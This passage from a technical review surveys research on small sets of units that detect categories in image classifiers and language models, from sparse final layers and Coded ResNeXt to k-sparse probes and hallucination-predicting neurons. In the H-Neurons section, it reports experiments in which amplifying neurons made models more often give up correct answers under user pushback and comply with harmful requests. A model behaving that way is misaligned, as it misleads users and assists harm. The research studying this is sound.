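The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights. The penalty includes the sum of the weights' absolute values, $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Raising $\lambda$ sets more of them to zero. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers with different values of $\lambda$ and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5 percent of the best.

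With only about 20 units per class, accuracy on ImageNet remained close to that of the dense layer. The researchers then tested both kinds of final layer without refitting any weights, once with only the ten units with the largest weights and once with all the others. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Places-10" is a selection of ten scene classes, and the adversarially trained network learned from images altered to fool it.

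| Network | Final layer | All units | Top 10 only | All but the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | dense | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | sparse | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Places-10 | dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Places-10 | sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

In the dense Places-10 layer, ten units are enough to classify as well as the full layer, but they aren't necessary, because the remaining two thousand or so units do just as well without them. In the sparse layer, removing the selected units reduces accuracy to 10 percent, which is equivalent to random guessing among ten classes.

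Both layers read the same units with the same activations. The sparse layer depends on its top ten units because the fitting procedure set the weights on nearly all the others to zero, not because the rest of the network lacks information. Someone who saw only the sparse layer could easily conclude that the network recognises a river from ten units alone.

The units with the largest weights in a dense layer can contribute little to accuracy. Wong and colleagues ran the same test on BERT, a language model, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The five units with the largest weights in the dense layer gave 53 percent accuracy, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 91.5 to 91.3 percent. In the sparse layer, the top five gave 90.4 percent, and removing them lowered accuracy to 50.9 percent.

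Wong and colleagues tested whether using fewer units per class achieved their goal of making networks easier to inspect. They showed people pictures of what five units for an unnamed class respond to, and asked which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. People chose correctly 63 percent of the time with units from the sparse layer and 36 percent with units from the dense layer. Guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time.

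### Five units per class

Twenty units are still a lot for a person to keep in mind. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) aimed for five in *QPM*, and their comparison shows when a sparse final layer fails. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 models, in percent, on 200 bird species, car models and ImageNet. The second row uses the fitting method of Wong and colleagues, with the layers below the final one frozen. In the last three rows, those layers were also retrained. SLDD-Model and Q-SENN are earlier designs by the same group.

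| Model | Units per class | Units in total | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense final layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse final layer, rest frozen | 5 | 807 to 1,627 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 50 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 50 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

Wong and colleagues found that, with frozen units, going from the full layer to about 20 units per class lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than two points. Going down to five, also with frozen units, lowers it by 18 points here. The two experiments started from slightly different networks, but accuracy clearly begins to drop steeply somewhere between 20 and five units. Retraining the lower layers recovers about 16 of the 18 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 therefore doesn't already have five units per ImageNet class that are enough to classify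 it well, but training can produce them with a loss of about two points.

QPM (short for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) gets there in three steps. Norrenbrock and colleagues first train or take over an ordinary dense network. Then they choose 50 of its 2,048 units and assign five of them to each class by solving an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{W,\,s}\;\; \sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

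Here $s_d$ is 1 if the model keeps unit $d$, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if it assigns unit $d$ to class $c$. The first term rewards assigning a unit to a class when the unit's activation correlates with the class label ($a_{cd}$). The second penalises keeping two units that relate to the classes in nearly the same way ($r_{dd'}$), and the third favours units that respond to a small region of the image ($b_d$). No two classes may have the same five units. The first term matters most, since leaving out the other two lowers accuracy on birds only from 85.1 to 84.6 percent.

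In the last step, they freeze the assignment and retrain the rest of the network so that the 50 units adapt to their classes. The score of a class is the unweighted sum of its five units' activations, with no constant added.

The limit of 50 units in total matters as much as the limit of five per class. PIP-Net, a model by another group, restricts only the number per class. On birds it uses 12 units per class and 731 in total, and for some units, 99 percent of the activation is on a single class. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that such a network represents each class separately. A unit that means "pelican" explains a pelican decision no better than the output unit does.

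With only 50 units, classes have to share them. The average unit is used for 20 bird species, or for 100 ImageNet classes. Each class can still have its own combination, because 50 units allow more than two million different sets of five. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman have four units in common and differ only in the fifth, which responds to the head. When a photograph of a Doberman did not show the head, the network classified it as a Rottweiler.

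The network's accuracy with five units per class does not show that five units can detect a class on their own, because that accuracy depends on comparing the scores of all the classes. All five of a class's units raise its score, and the evidence against it comes from the other 45, which raise the scores of other classes. A detector built from only the five pelican units would have to compare the pelican score with a threshold instead, and the grids from the 2018 experiment suggest that it might accept far too many images.

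The choice of units matters more when the total falls below 50. With 20 units, QPM's lead over the group's earlier designs on birds grows to 1.5 points. *CHiQPM* (2025), the successor to QPM, adds a hierarchy of classes to the same kind of compact description. It can return a set of related classes instead of a single answer, and it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to adjust the size of the set so that it includes the right class at a chosen rate. Its reported accuracy for single answers is the best among compact models.

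### Random subsets as a control

None of these experiments compares the chosen units with a random set of the same size. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) includes this control. The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, drew units at random from a layer, and trained one linear read-out on those units and another on the full layer, both for a new set of images. Under their *diffused redundancy* hypothesis, many units carry overlapping information about the classes, so the two read-outs should be about equally accurate.

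How well the hypothesis held depended on how the network had been trained and on the new dataset, both of which greatly affected the accuracy of a classifier trained on part of the layer. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet showed much more redundancy than an ordinary one.

They also measured how similar a random part of the layer is to the whole, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of units by whether they agree on which images are alike. In its common linear form, with each unit's mean activation subtracted,

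$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two sets on the same images and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 for identical sets. In the adversarially trained network, a random 10 percent of the units had a similarity of more than 90 percent with the full layer. In a layer of 2,048 units that means about 205.

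A similarity of 90 percent does not guarantee 90 percent of the accuracy. The formula squares the products, so the largest differences among images affect the result most. Two sets of units can score as very similar because both separate birds from vehicles, even if one no longer distinguishes pelicans from herons. This may partly explain why the read-outs' accuracy depended so much on the dataset.

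Good accuracy from a small set of units is stronger evidence that those units are special when the set is a smaller share of the layer. A read-out that does well on the best tenth of a layer is weak evidence, because in some networks almost any tenth might be enough. The choice of units clearly matters at much smaller sizes. In the GoogLeNet experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues, a read-out from ten of the 5,484 filters was far more accurate when conductance picked the filters than when activation did. The 41 units of a class expert, 1 percent of a layer, fall between these cases. The 40 filters that a typical PASCAL class needs are more than a tenth of their layer, so a random 40 might do nearly as well. It would be easy to test random sets of exactly 41 units and 40 filters as controls.

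The existing network may also be unable to use redundancy that a new read-out can exploit. In Wong and colleagues' table, removing the ten largest weights from the dense layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by 27 points, even though about two thousand units remained. A refitted layer could probably have recovered much of that accuracy from the remaining units.

### Branches assigned before training

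Avranas and Kountouris (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, decided which parts of a network each class may use before they trained it. Their starting point was ResNeXt, an image classifier made of blocks with several parallel branches. Each branch $\mathcal{T}_n$ is a small network of three convolutional layers, and the block adds the branch outputs to its own input:

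$$y = x + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{T}_n(x)$$

For each block, every class gets a *code word*, a list of $N$ ones and zeros in which a one means that the branch should be active for that class. The CIFAR-10 version has ten branches per block. Each class can use all ten in the early blocks, five in the middle blocks and three in the last blocks. In the last blocks, airplane has the code word 1001001000, so it uses branches 1, 4 and 7, while automobile uses 2, 3 and 7.

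Avranas and Kountouris chose the code words so that every branch serves about the same number of classes and any two classes share as few branches as possible. They deliberately ignored what the classes look like. For example, branch 7 in those last blocks serves airplanes, automobiles and cats.

Training enforces the code words through an extra loss. Let $E_n$ be the average squared output of branch $n$, which they call its energy, after rescaling so that the energies of all $N$ branches add up to $N$. If $w_n$ is the branch's digit in the code word and $r$ is the share of branches allowed (3/10 in the last blocks), the loss for the block is

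$$L_{\text{code}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(r\,E_n - w_n\big)^4$$

This term is zero when the forbidden branches output nothing and the allowed ones share the energy equally. Each allowed branch then has energy $1/r$, so $r E_n = 1$. The fourth power keeps the penalty low for small deviations but raises it steeply for large ones. When Avranas and Kountouris replaced it with the square, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.4 to 93.1 percent, and with the absolute value it fell to 87.1 percent. They also switched off whole branches at random during training, a form of dropout that proved essential for good detectors.

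Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets when each class was restricted to a few units, from 93.7 to 94.4 percent on CIFAR-10, from 76.9 to 78.8 percent on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes), and from 79.5 to 80.2 percent on ImageNet.

Removing branches confirmed that they had specialised. Accuracy fell further as the researchers removed more of a class's branches from a late block, but it stayed the same or rose slightly when they removed the other branches. The difference was much smaller in earlier blocks, presumably because nearly every class needs the same simple features. Removing all of a class's branches from one block did not always ruin accuracy, since the block still passes on its input $x$.

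The pattern of active branches is a code for the class. The last block has only 32 branches, each used for about 250 classes, but comparing their energies with the thousand code words identified the right ImageNet class for 73.4 percent of images.

To extract a detector for one class, Avranas and Kountouris removed every branch outside the class's code words from all blocks and kept only that class's score in the final layer. They retrained nothing and fitted only the threshold for a "yes", choosing the value that gave the best F1 score on the training images. On CIFAR-10 the detectors kept 38 percent of the network's weights. The table gives the detectors' averages over the ten classes.

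| Detector, CIFAR-10 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from Coded ResNeXt | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Extracted from ordinary ResNeXt | 13% | 56% | about 21% |
| Full ordinary ResNeXt, one class score with a threshold | 79% | 94% | 86% |

In this test, one image in ten belongs to the class, so a detector that accepts every image has a precision of 10 percent and an F1 score of 18 percent. The detectors from the ordinary network are only slightly better. They have a precision of 13 percent at a recall of 56 percent, which means they also accept roughly 42 percent of the images outside the class.

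For the coded network, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 percent. That is very good when one image in ten is a member, but if only one in a thousand were, as in the ImageNet validation set, the detector's precision would be about 11 percent. Avranas and Kountouris recognise this problem, and in their ImageNet test they use only 450 randomly chosen non-members for every 50 members.

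The last row also understates how well the full network can do, because it uses a single class score and ignores the other nine. The ordinary ResNeXt normally picks the class with the highest score, and it classifies 93.7 percent of the images correctly that way. Its average recall and its precision over all answers combined are also 93.7 percent. The extracted detectors match that precision, but their recall is about 17 points lower.

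The row for the ordinary ResNeXt is harder to interpret. Avranas and Kountouris say only that they tried to extract detectors from it "likewise". An ordinary network has no code words, so they presumably used the coded network's, which would make the choice of branches arbitrary. If so, the 13 percent shows that an arbitrary set of branches fails, but not whether a set chosen by influence or conductance would have worked. The test is also far harsher than the 2018 experiment, since it cuts most of the blocks at once rather than a single layer.

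In a variant of the design, the researchers joined the branch outputs side by side instead of adding them, and the extracted detectors had a precision below 20 percent. They think the next block can then detect which branches output zero and learn to rely on that information, so removing those branches disrupts it. When the outputs are added, a branch that outputs zero does not affect the result.

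Narrowing the paths further lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 78.1 to 76.6 percent in a shorter training run. The narrower paths gave each class 8 of the 32 branches in the second-to-last group of blocks and 4 in the last, down from 16 and 8, and also limited each class to 16 branches in the group before those.

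## Small sets of neurons for a category in language models

A language model reads a text and gives a score to every token, roughly a word, that could come next. It has no fixed list of classes as an image classifier does, so a "class" can be a property of the text, such as being in French or containing a false answer, or a choice between next words, such as "is" or "are".

A language model has no output unit for a property of the text such as being in French, so experimenters have to supply the labels themselves, and they usually train a read-out. For a choice between next words, the model already scores each word, so experimenters can keep or remove units without training anything new.

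Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The units in the middle of the feed-forward network are the model's neurons. If $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the network at one token, neuron $j$ in a recent model outputs

$$z_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

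where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are trained weights and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs. Each neuron also has a trained output vector $d_j$, and the network's output is the sum of all the $z_j d_j$. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, so a set of 41 would be less than 0.01 percent of them.

### Read-outs limited to k neurons

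In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained *k-sparse probes*, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 yes/no properties, including the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person.

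Choosing the $k$ neurons is hard because even a layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, which gives about two million possible pairs and 1.4 billion possible triples. For small $k$, the researchers used a search algorithm that can prove it has found the best set. For larger $k$, they shortlisted the neurons whose mean activation differed most between members and non-members of the category and fitted a probe to them. They then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and refitted the probe, going from 256 neurons down to one. They scored each probe by F1 on held-out text.

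A single neuron is often enough to identify a property of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that is active almost only on French text, another for code in the Go programming language, and another for US Patent Office documents. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but the Go neuron responds to it only in Go code.

For each of 21 two-word expressions, such as "social security", the researchers looked for neurons that respond to the whole expression but not to phrases sharing just one of its words. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because few other phrases activate all three. This is a case of superposition, in which a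 layer represents more features than it has neurons.

One neuron is therefore enough if the non-members are phrases like "social worker", but a detector for ordinary text needs about three. As with the image detectors, the number of neurons needed depends on which non-members are in the test.

A neuron can also have a high F1 score for a category while responding mostly to something else. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but more than half of the tokens that activated it were from section titles. The negative examples in that test were sampled at random from all other text, where section titles are rare, so these false positives barely lowered the score.

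A property may need several neurons because of how the experimenter defined it. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for athletes in different sports, so a probe for the broad category "athlete" needs several of them, although each sport needs only one. A probe for a category as narrow as living female soccer players might need three neurons, because it has to combine being alive, being female and playing soccer.

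*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that information about verbs is spread over many neurons, while information about interjections is spread over fewer.

Whether larger models need fewer neurons to detect a property depends on the property. As the Pythia models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons, but detection of parts of speech and two-word expressions changed little. For some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons. This may be because a large model splits a broad property into narrower ones. For example, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, where a small model has one neuron for capital letters.

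### Information that the model may not use

Being able to classify a category from a few units doesn't show whether the model itself uses those units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied multilingual BERT, which represents each word by 768 units per layer, and tested grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages and three layers, for a total of 156 combinations.

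They compared three rankings of the units. One used the weights of a linear read-out. Another added units one at a time according to how much they helped a read-out that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The last needed no read-out at all and scored unit $j$ by how much its mean activation $q_j$ differs between the values of the attribute:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,\,z'} \lvert q_j(z) - q_j(z') \rvert$$

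They then trained both kinds of read-out on the top units of each ranking, the bottom units, and random units. In almost half of the combinations, the top units always beat random ones, which always beat the bottom ones. In the others, one kind of read-out did better with random or even bottom-ranked units than the other kind did with its own top units. A high score can therefore come from a better read-out rather than a better choice of units.

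Antverg and Belinkov gave every word a random label and checked how well each read-out could learn the labels. The read-out that assumes bell-shaped distributions learned them better, so some of its accuracy on real attributes probably came from memorising individual words.

Changing the activations of the top-ranked units and measuring the effect on the model's predictions for an attribute can show which units the model uses. In this test, the ranking by difference in means picked units that the model used more than those from the other two rankings, although it was not the best ranking for read-outs. The units that carry information about an attribute overlap with the units that the model uses for it, but the two sets are not the same.

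This objection applies to any k-sparse probe, even one that uses provably the best $k$ neurons, because "best" refers only to how well the read-out fits. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed it by setting single neurons to zero. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the French neuron raised the error in predicting the next token by an average of 8 percent on French text and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2 percent, so that neuron may be sufficient for recognising French even though the model's predictions of French text barely depend on it.

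### Subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement allows a more direct test, because the model's own output includes a score for each verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", it should score "have" higher than "has".

Several of the researchers behind the 2018 image experiment worked on this task in a later study. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in an internal memory. They split the influence of the subject's number on the verb into separate contributions from every path through the network. For an input $s$ and an output $t$, the chain rule of calculus gives

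$$\chi = \sum_{p\,:\,s \to t} \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{(n_1 \to n_2)\,\in\,p} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}\Big]$$

The sum runs over the paths $p$ from $s$ to $t$, and the product multiplies the derivatives along each path. Most of the influence ran along a single path, which includes two neurons that earlier researchers had already linked to the subject's number. When a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, the subject's influence stayed as strong, but the other noun pushed the verb toward the wrong number along an equivalent path. Lu and colleagues also report that a compression test based on these paths confirmed where agreement is located in the network.

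In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to control agreement. With about 200, the results are nearly perfect on both of their measures, one for keeping the neurons and one for removing them.

They used four sentence patterns, such as "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers like". For each pattern, 300 pairs of sentences served to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. Let $m$ be the average margin, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. To test a set $C$, the researchers left the neurons in $C$ alone and fixed all the others at their mean activations:

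$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin when every neuron is fixed. *Completeness*, which is unrelated to the completeness of conductance, uses the same formula but fixes only the neurons in $C$. The ideal set has a faithfulness of 1, which means it is sufficient, and a completeness of 0, which means it is necessary.

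Suppose the full model has a margin of 6, the model with every neuron fixed has a margin of 1, and the model with only the chosen neurons varying has a margin of 5.5. The faithfulness of the chosen set is then (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 90 percent. The formula subtracts the margin the model reaches without any varying neurons. The attention heads still work in this test, and they could carry some information about the subject to the verb by themselves. So 200 neurons can replace the full set of neurons, but not the rest of the model.

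The size of the set depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a unit. Earlier studies of this kind had often used the numbers in the feed-forward network's output, which is the sum of all the $z_j d_j$. Arora and colleagues used the activations $z_j$ instead, which made the sets about 100 times smaller. They suspect that the individual $z_j$ are more meaningful because the network applies $\sigma$ to each neuron separately.

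A better ranking method reduced the number further. The researchers started with a version of Integrated Gradients that moves a neuron's activation step by step from its value on a sentence with the opposite number, $x'$, to its value on the actual sentence, $x$. They then switched to a method called RelP:

$$\text{RelP}_j = \big(z_j(x) - z_j(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial z_j}$$

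The margin $m_{\text{lin}}$ comes from a simplified copy of the model, with the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts frozen at their values for $x$. The gradient then needs one calculation instead of ten. Each neuron's output is still a product of two terms. For a product $ab$, multiplying each factor by its derivative and adding the results gives $ab + ba = 2ab$, which counts the product twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product so that the neurons' shares add up correctly.

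RelP is closely related to gradient × activation, the measure that best predicted the effect of removing single filters from GoogLeNet. On the MIB benchmark, however, which ranks whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, RelP only matched the average score of a simpler gradient method for Llama 3.1.

With RelP, the sets of neurons were about as small as the sets of sparse autoencoder latents trained on the same part of the network, though many researchers had expected neurons to do worse. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of units, called latents, few of which are active at once. With Integrated Gradients, latents gave somewhat smaller sets than neurons. Neurons were also competitive with latents in two models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

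The figure of 200 counts the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of different neurons is smaller. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron that responds to plural subjects ranks high at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". But each sentence pattern has its own set, and agreement in ordinary text, which is much more varied, could need many more neurons than any one set contains.

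Arora and colleagues also removed connections, starting from the thousand highest-ranked neurons, and had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The same researchers studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question, and from these they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 neurons formed groups related to Texas, to capitals and to the answer "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron that responds to state capitals usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

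They also excluded 12 neurons that ranked high on every task and at many positions in the text. These resemble unit 3 in the three-unit example, which was very active but never affected the choice. For the capitals questions, the quantity of interest was the sum of the top five scores rather than the difference between two answers' scores, so a neuron that raises all the scores could rank high without helping choose among them.

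### Neurons that predict false answers

Language models sometimes give plausible but false answers, called hallucinations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *H-Neurons* that less than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons are enough to predict when this happens.

They asked each model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times per question, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every neuron, they then calculated its share of the layer's output,

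$$\frac{\lVert z_j d_j \rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_i \big\rVert}$$

and averaged this over the words of the answer itself and, separately, over the rest of the response. A linear read-out learned to separate the words of false answers from everything else. Most of its weights were zero, because it used the same kind of penalty as the sparse final layers for ImageNet. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

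The table gives the read-out's accuracy in percent, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions. The last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
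| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The sets contain only about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, they outperformed randomly chosen neurons by 14 to 20 points. The random neurons also did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of the information is spread widely across neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons did worse than random ones on invented things.

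An accuracy of about 78 percent on a test with equal numbers of true and false answers is modest for a practical detector. If only one answer in ten were false, and the read-out were equally accurate on true and false answers, about 29 percent of the answers it flagged as false would be false.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 and measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, and more steeply in the three smaller models. In one exception, the rate at which Gemma-3-4B gave in to the user's objections first rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general,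 and that making up an answer is one form of compliance.

An independent test supports the detection claim more than the claim about behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-4B and on MedGemma, a medical version of the same model, but labelled whole responses instead of single words. They needed only two to nine neurons per detector. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemma's detectors reached 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from the web.

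Cavus and colleagues say two of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare how far AUROC exceeds 0.5 with the original gains in accuracy over random neurons, which are different quantities. Balanced accuracy is a fairer comparison. Their detector trained on TriviaQA scored 71 percent on TriviaQA, 78 percent on BioASQ and 65 percent on NQ-Open. Gao and colleagues reported 77, 71 and 71 percent for the same model. The two studies agree fairly well, and the newer detector used about a quarter as many neurons.

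Intervening had small effects. Setting nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2 percent, so only about one point of the drop seems specific to the chosen neurons. In MedGemma, setting seven neurons to zero lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6 to 47.7 percent, while setting random neurons to zero raised it to 50.4 percent, a larger change. Cavus and colleagues count both drops as statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that these neurons control false answers.

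Silencing the neurons made the model less accurate, which is also surprising. If the neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have made the model more accurate. The compliance explanation might account for the drop, since a model that is less inclined to answer could also lose some correct guesses. But doubling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy too, so the neurons may work best at their normal values.

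The procedure's choice of neurons varies considerably with the data. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selected set. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled training data, two selections shared on average 45 to 69 percent of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, but every detector did better than guessing on the other two sets, which suggests that the nine neurons represent a much larger group with similar information.

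### Sparse autoencoder latents as detectors

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to get a small set of units for a property. In its simplest form, it turns a list of activations $x$ into latents $a$ and then tries to reconstruct $x$ from them:

$$a = \max(0,\; Wx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = Va + c \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The last term penalises the sum of the latents' activations, so only a few latents are active on any input. Training does not specify which properties the latents should represent, so a researcher who wants a detector for French has to search the latents after training for one that is active on French text. The researcher can then score that latent by precision and recall.

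Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when such a latent can exist. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. They say a latent *detects* a concept if it is active on every member, meaning its recall is 1. A latent that is always active therefore detects every concept. A latent *separates* a concept if it is active on every member and nothing else in the data, meaning its precision and recall are both 1.

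Each latent divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore separate a concept $C$ from the other inputs $D$ only if such a boundary fits between them:

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

$\text{Conv}(C)$ is the smallest region that contains $C$ and has no dents or gaps, and the bar adds its edge. The condition is weaker if a detector is positive only when several latents are all active. $\text{Conv}(C)$ must then exclude the other inputs and their limit points, but it may overlap the region between them.

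If restaurant reviews are arranged along a line from one star to five, a single latent can pick out the five-star reviews. Picking out the three-star reviews takes two latents, one active above two stars and one active below four, because there are other reviews on both sides. The three-star reviews are those where both latents are active. No number of latents combined this way can pick out just the one-star and five-star reviews, because any unbroken stretch of the line that includes both ends also includes the middle.

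Combining latents also makes it possible to represent more concepts than there are latents. If every concept needs its own set of at most $k$ out of $d$ latents, the number of concepts cannot exceed

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j}$$

Representing a thousand concepts takes a thousand latents if each concept uses only one, but 45 latents provide enough combinations if each concept can use up to two. Those combinations may not match the concepts anyone wants.

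In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues rank the latents by their individual F1 scores for a concept and accept an input only if the top $N$ are all active. Adding a latent never makes this rule accept more inputs, so recall cannot rise as $N$ grows. F1 therefore improves only if the added latents remove enough false positives to make up for the members they wrongly reject.

These theorems concern what latents could represent if someone could freely choose their weights. Training may produce different weights. One known problem is *feature absorption*, in which a latent that seems to mark a property stays inactive on some examples that have it because a more specific latent activates in its place. Arora and colleagues, citing Chanin and colleagues, list this among the drawbacks of sparse autoencoders.

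The penalty on activations explains why training might favour this. Suppose one latent marks cities and another marks Paris, with perpendicular output vectors of length one. If both have an activation of 1 on the word "Paris", the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single Paris latent whose output vector, also of length one, points halfway between those two can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty is therefore lower if the city latent stays inactive on "Paris".

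The city latent would then miss every mention of Paris. Its recall would fall only by the share of city names that are "Paris", and its precision would still be perfect, so a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it would see nothing wrong. Requiring other latents to be active as well cannot recover the missed mentions, but a read-out with positive weights on both latents can. A property that seems to need one latent may therefore need several.

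A read-out trained directly on the model's activations avoids this problem because it learns from the labels. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues among the evidence that such supervised methods often outperform sparse autoencoders.

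## Why a small set can suffice and whether it is unique

Researchers have found small sets of units that classify a category well in both image classifiers and language models. Basic statistics suggest that such sets should be common, even in a layer with no units reserved for any category.

### How accuracy grows with the number of units

Suppose a unit's activation averages δ standard deviations higher on pelican photographs than on other photographs, and the activations within each group follow a bell curve. (If the activation is lower on pelicans, flip its sign.) A detector with its threshold halfway between the two averages has a balanced accuracy of Φ(δ/2), where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below the point t standard deviations above its mean. For δ = 0.5, the balanced accuracy is 60 percent, not much better than guessing.

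Now add up the activations of $k$ such units. The gap between the two averages grows to $k\delta$. The noise grows more slowly, because one unit's upward fluctuations partly cancel another's downward ones. How well they cancel depends on the noise correlation ρ, the tendency of two units to be high or low together on photographs of the same group. The variance of the sum is $k + k(k-1)\rho$, so the separation $d$ of the combined signal, in standard deviations, satisfies

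$$d^2 = \frac{(k\delta)^2}{k + k(k-1)\rho} = \frac{k\,\delta^2}{1+(k-1)\rho} \qquad\qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

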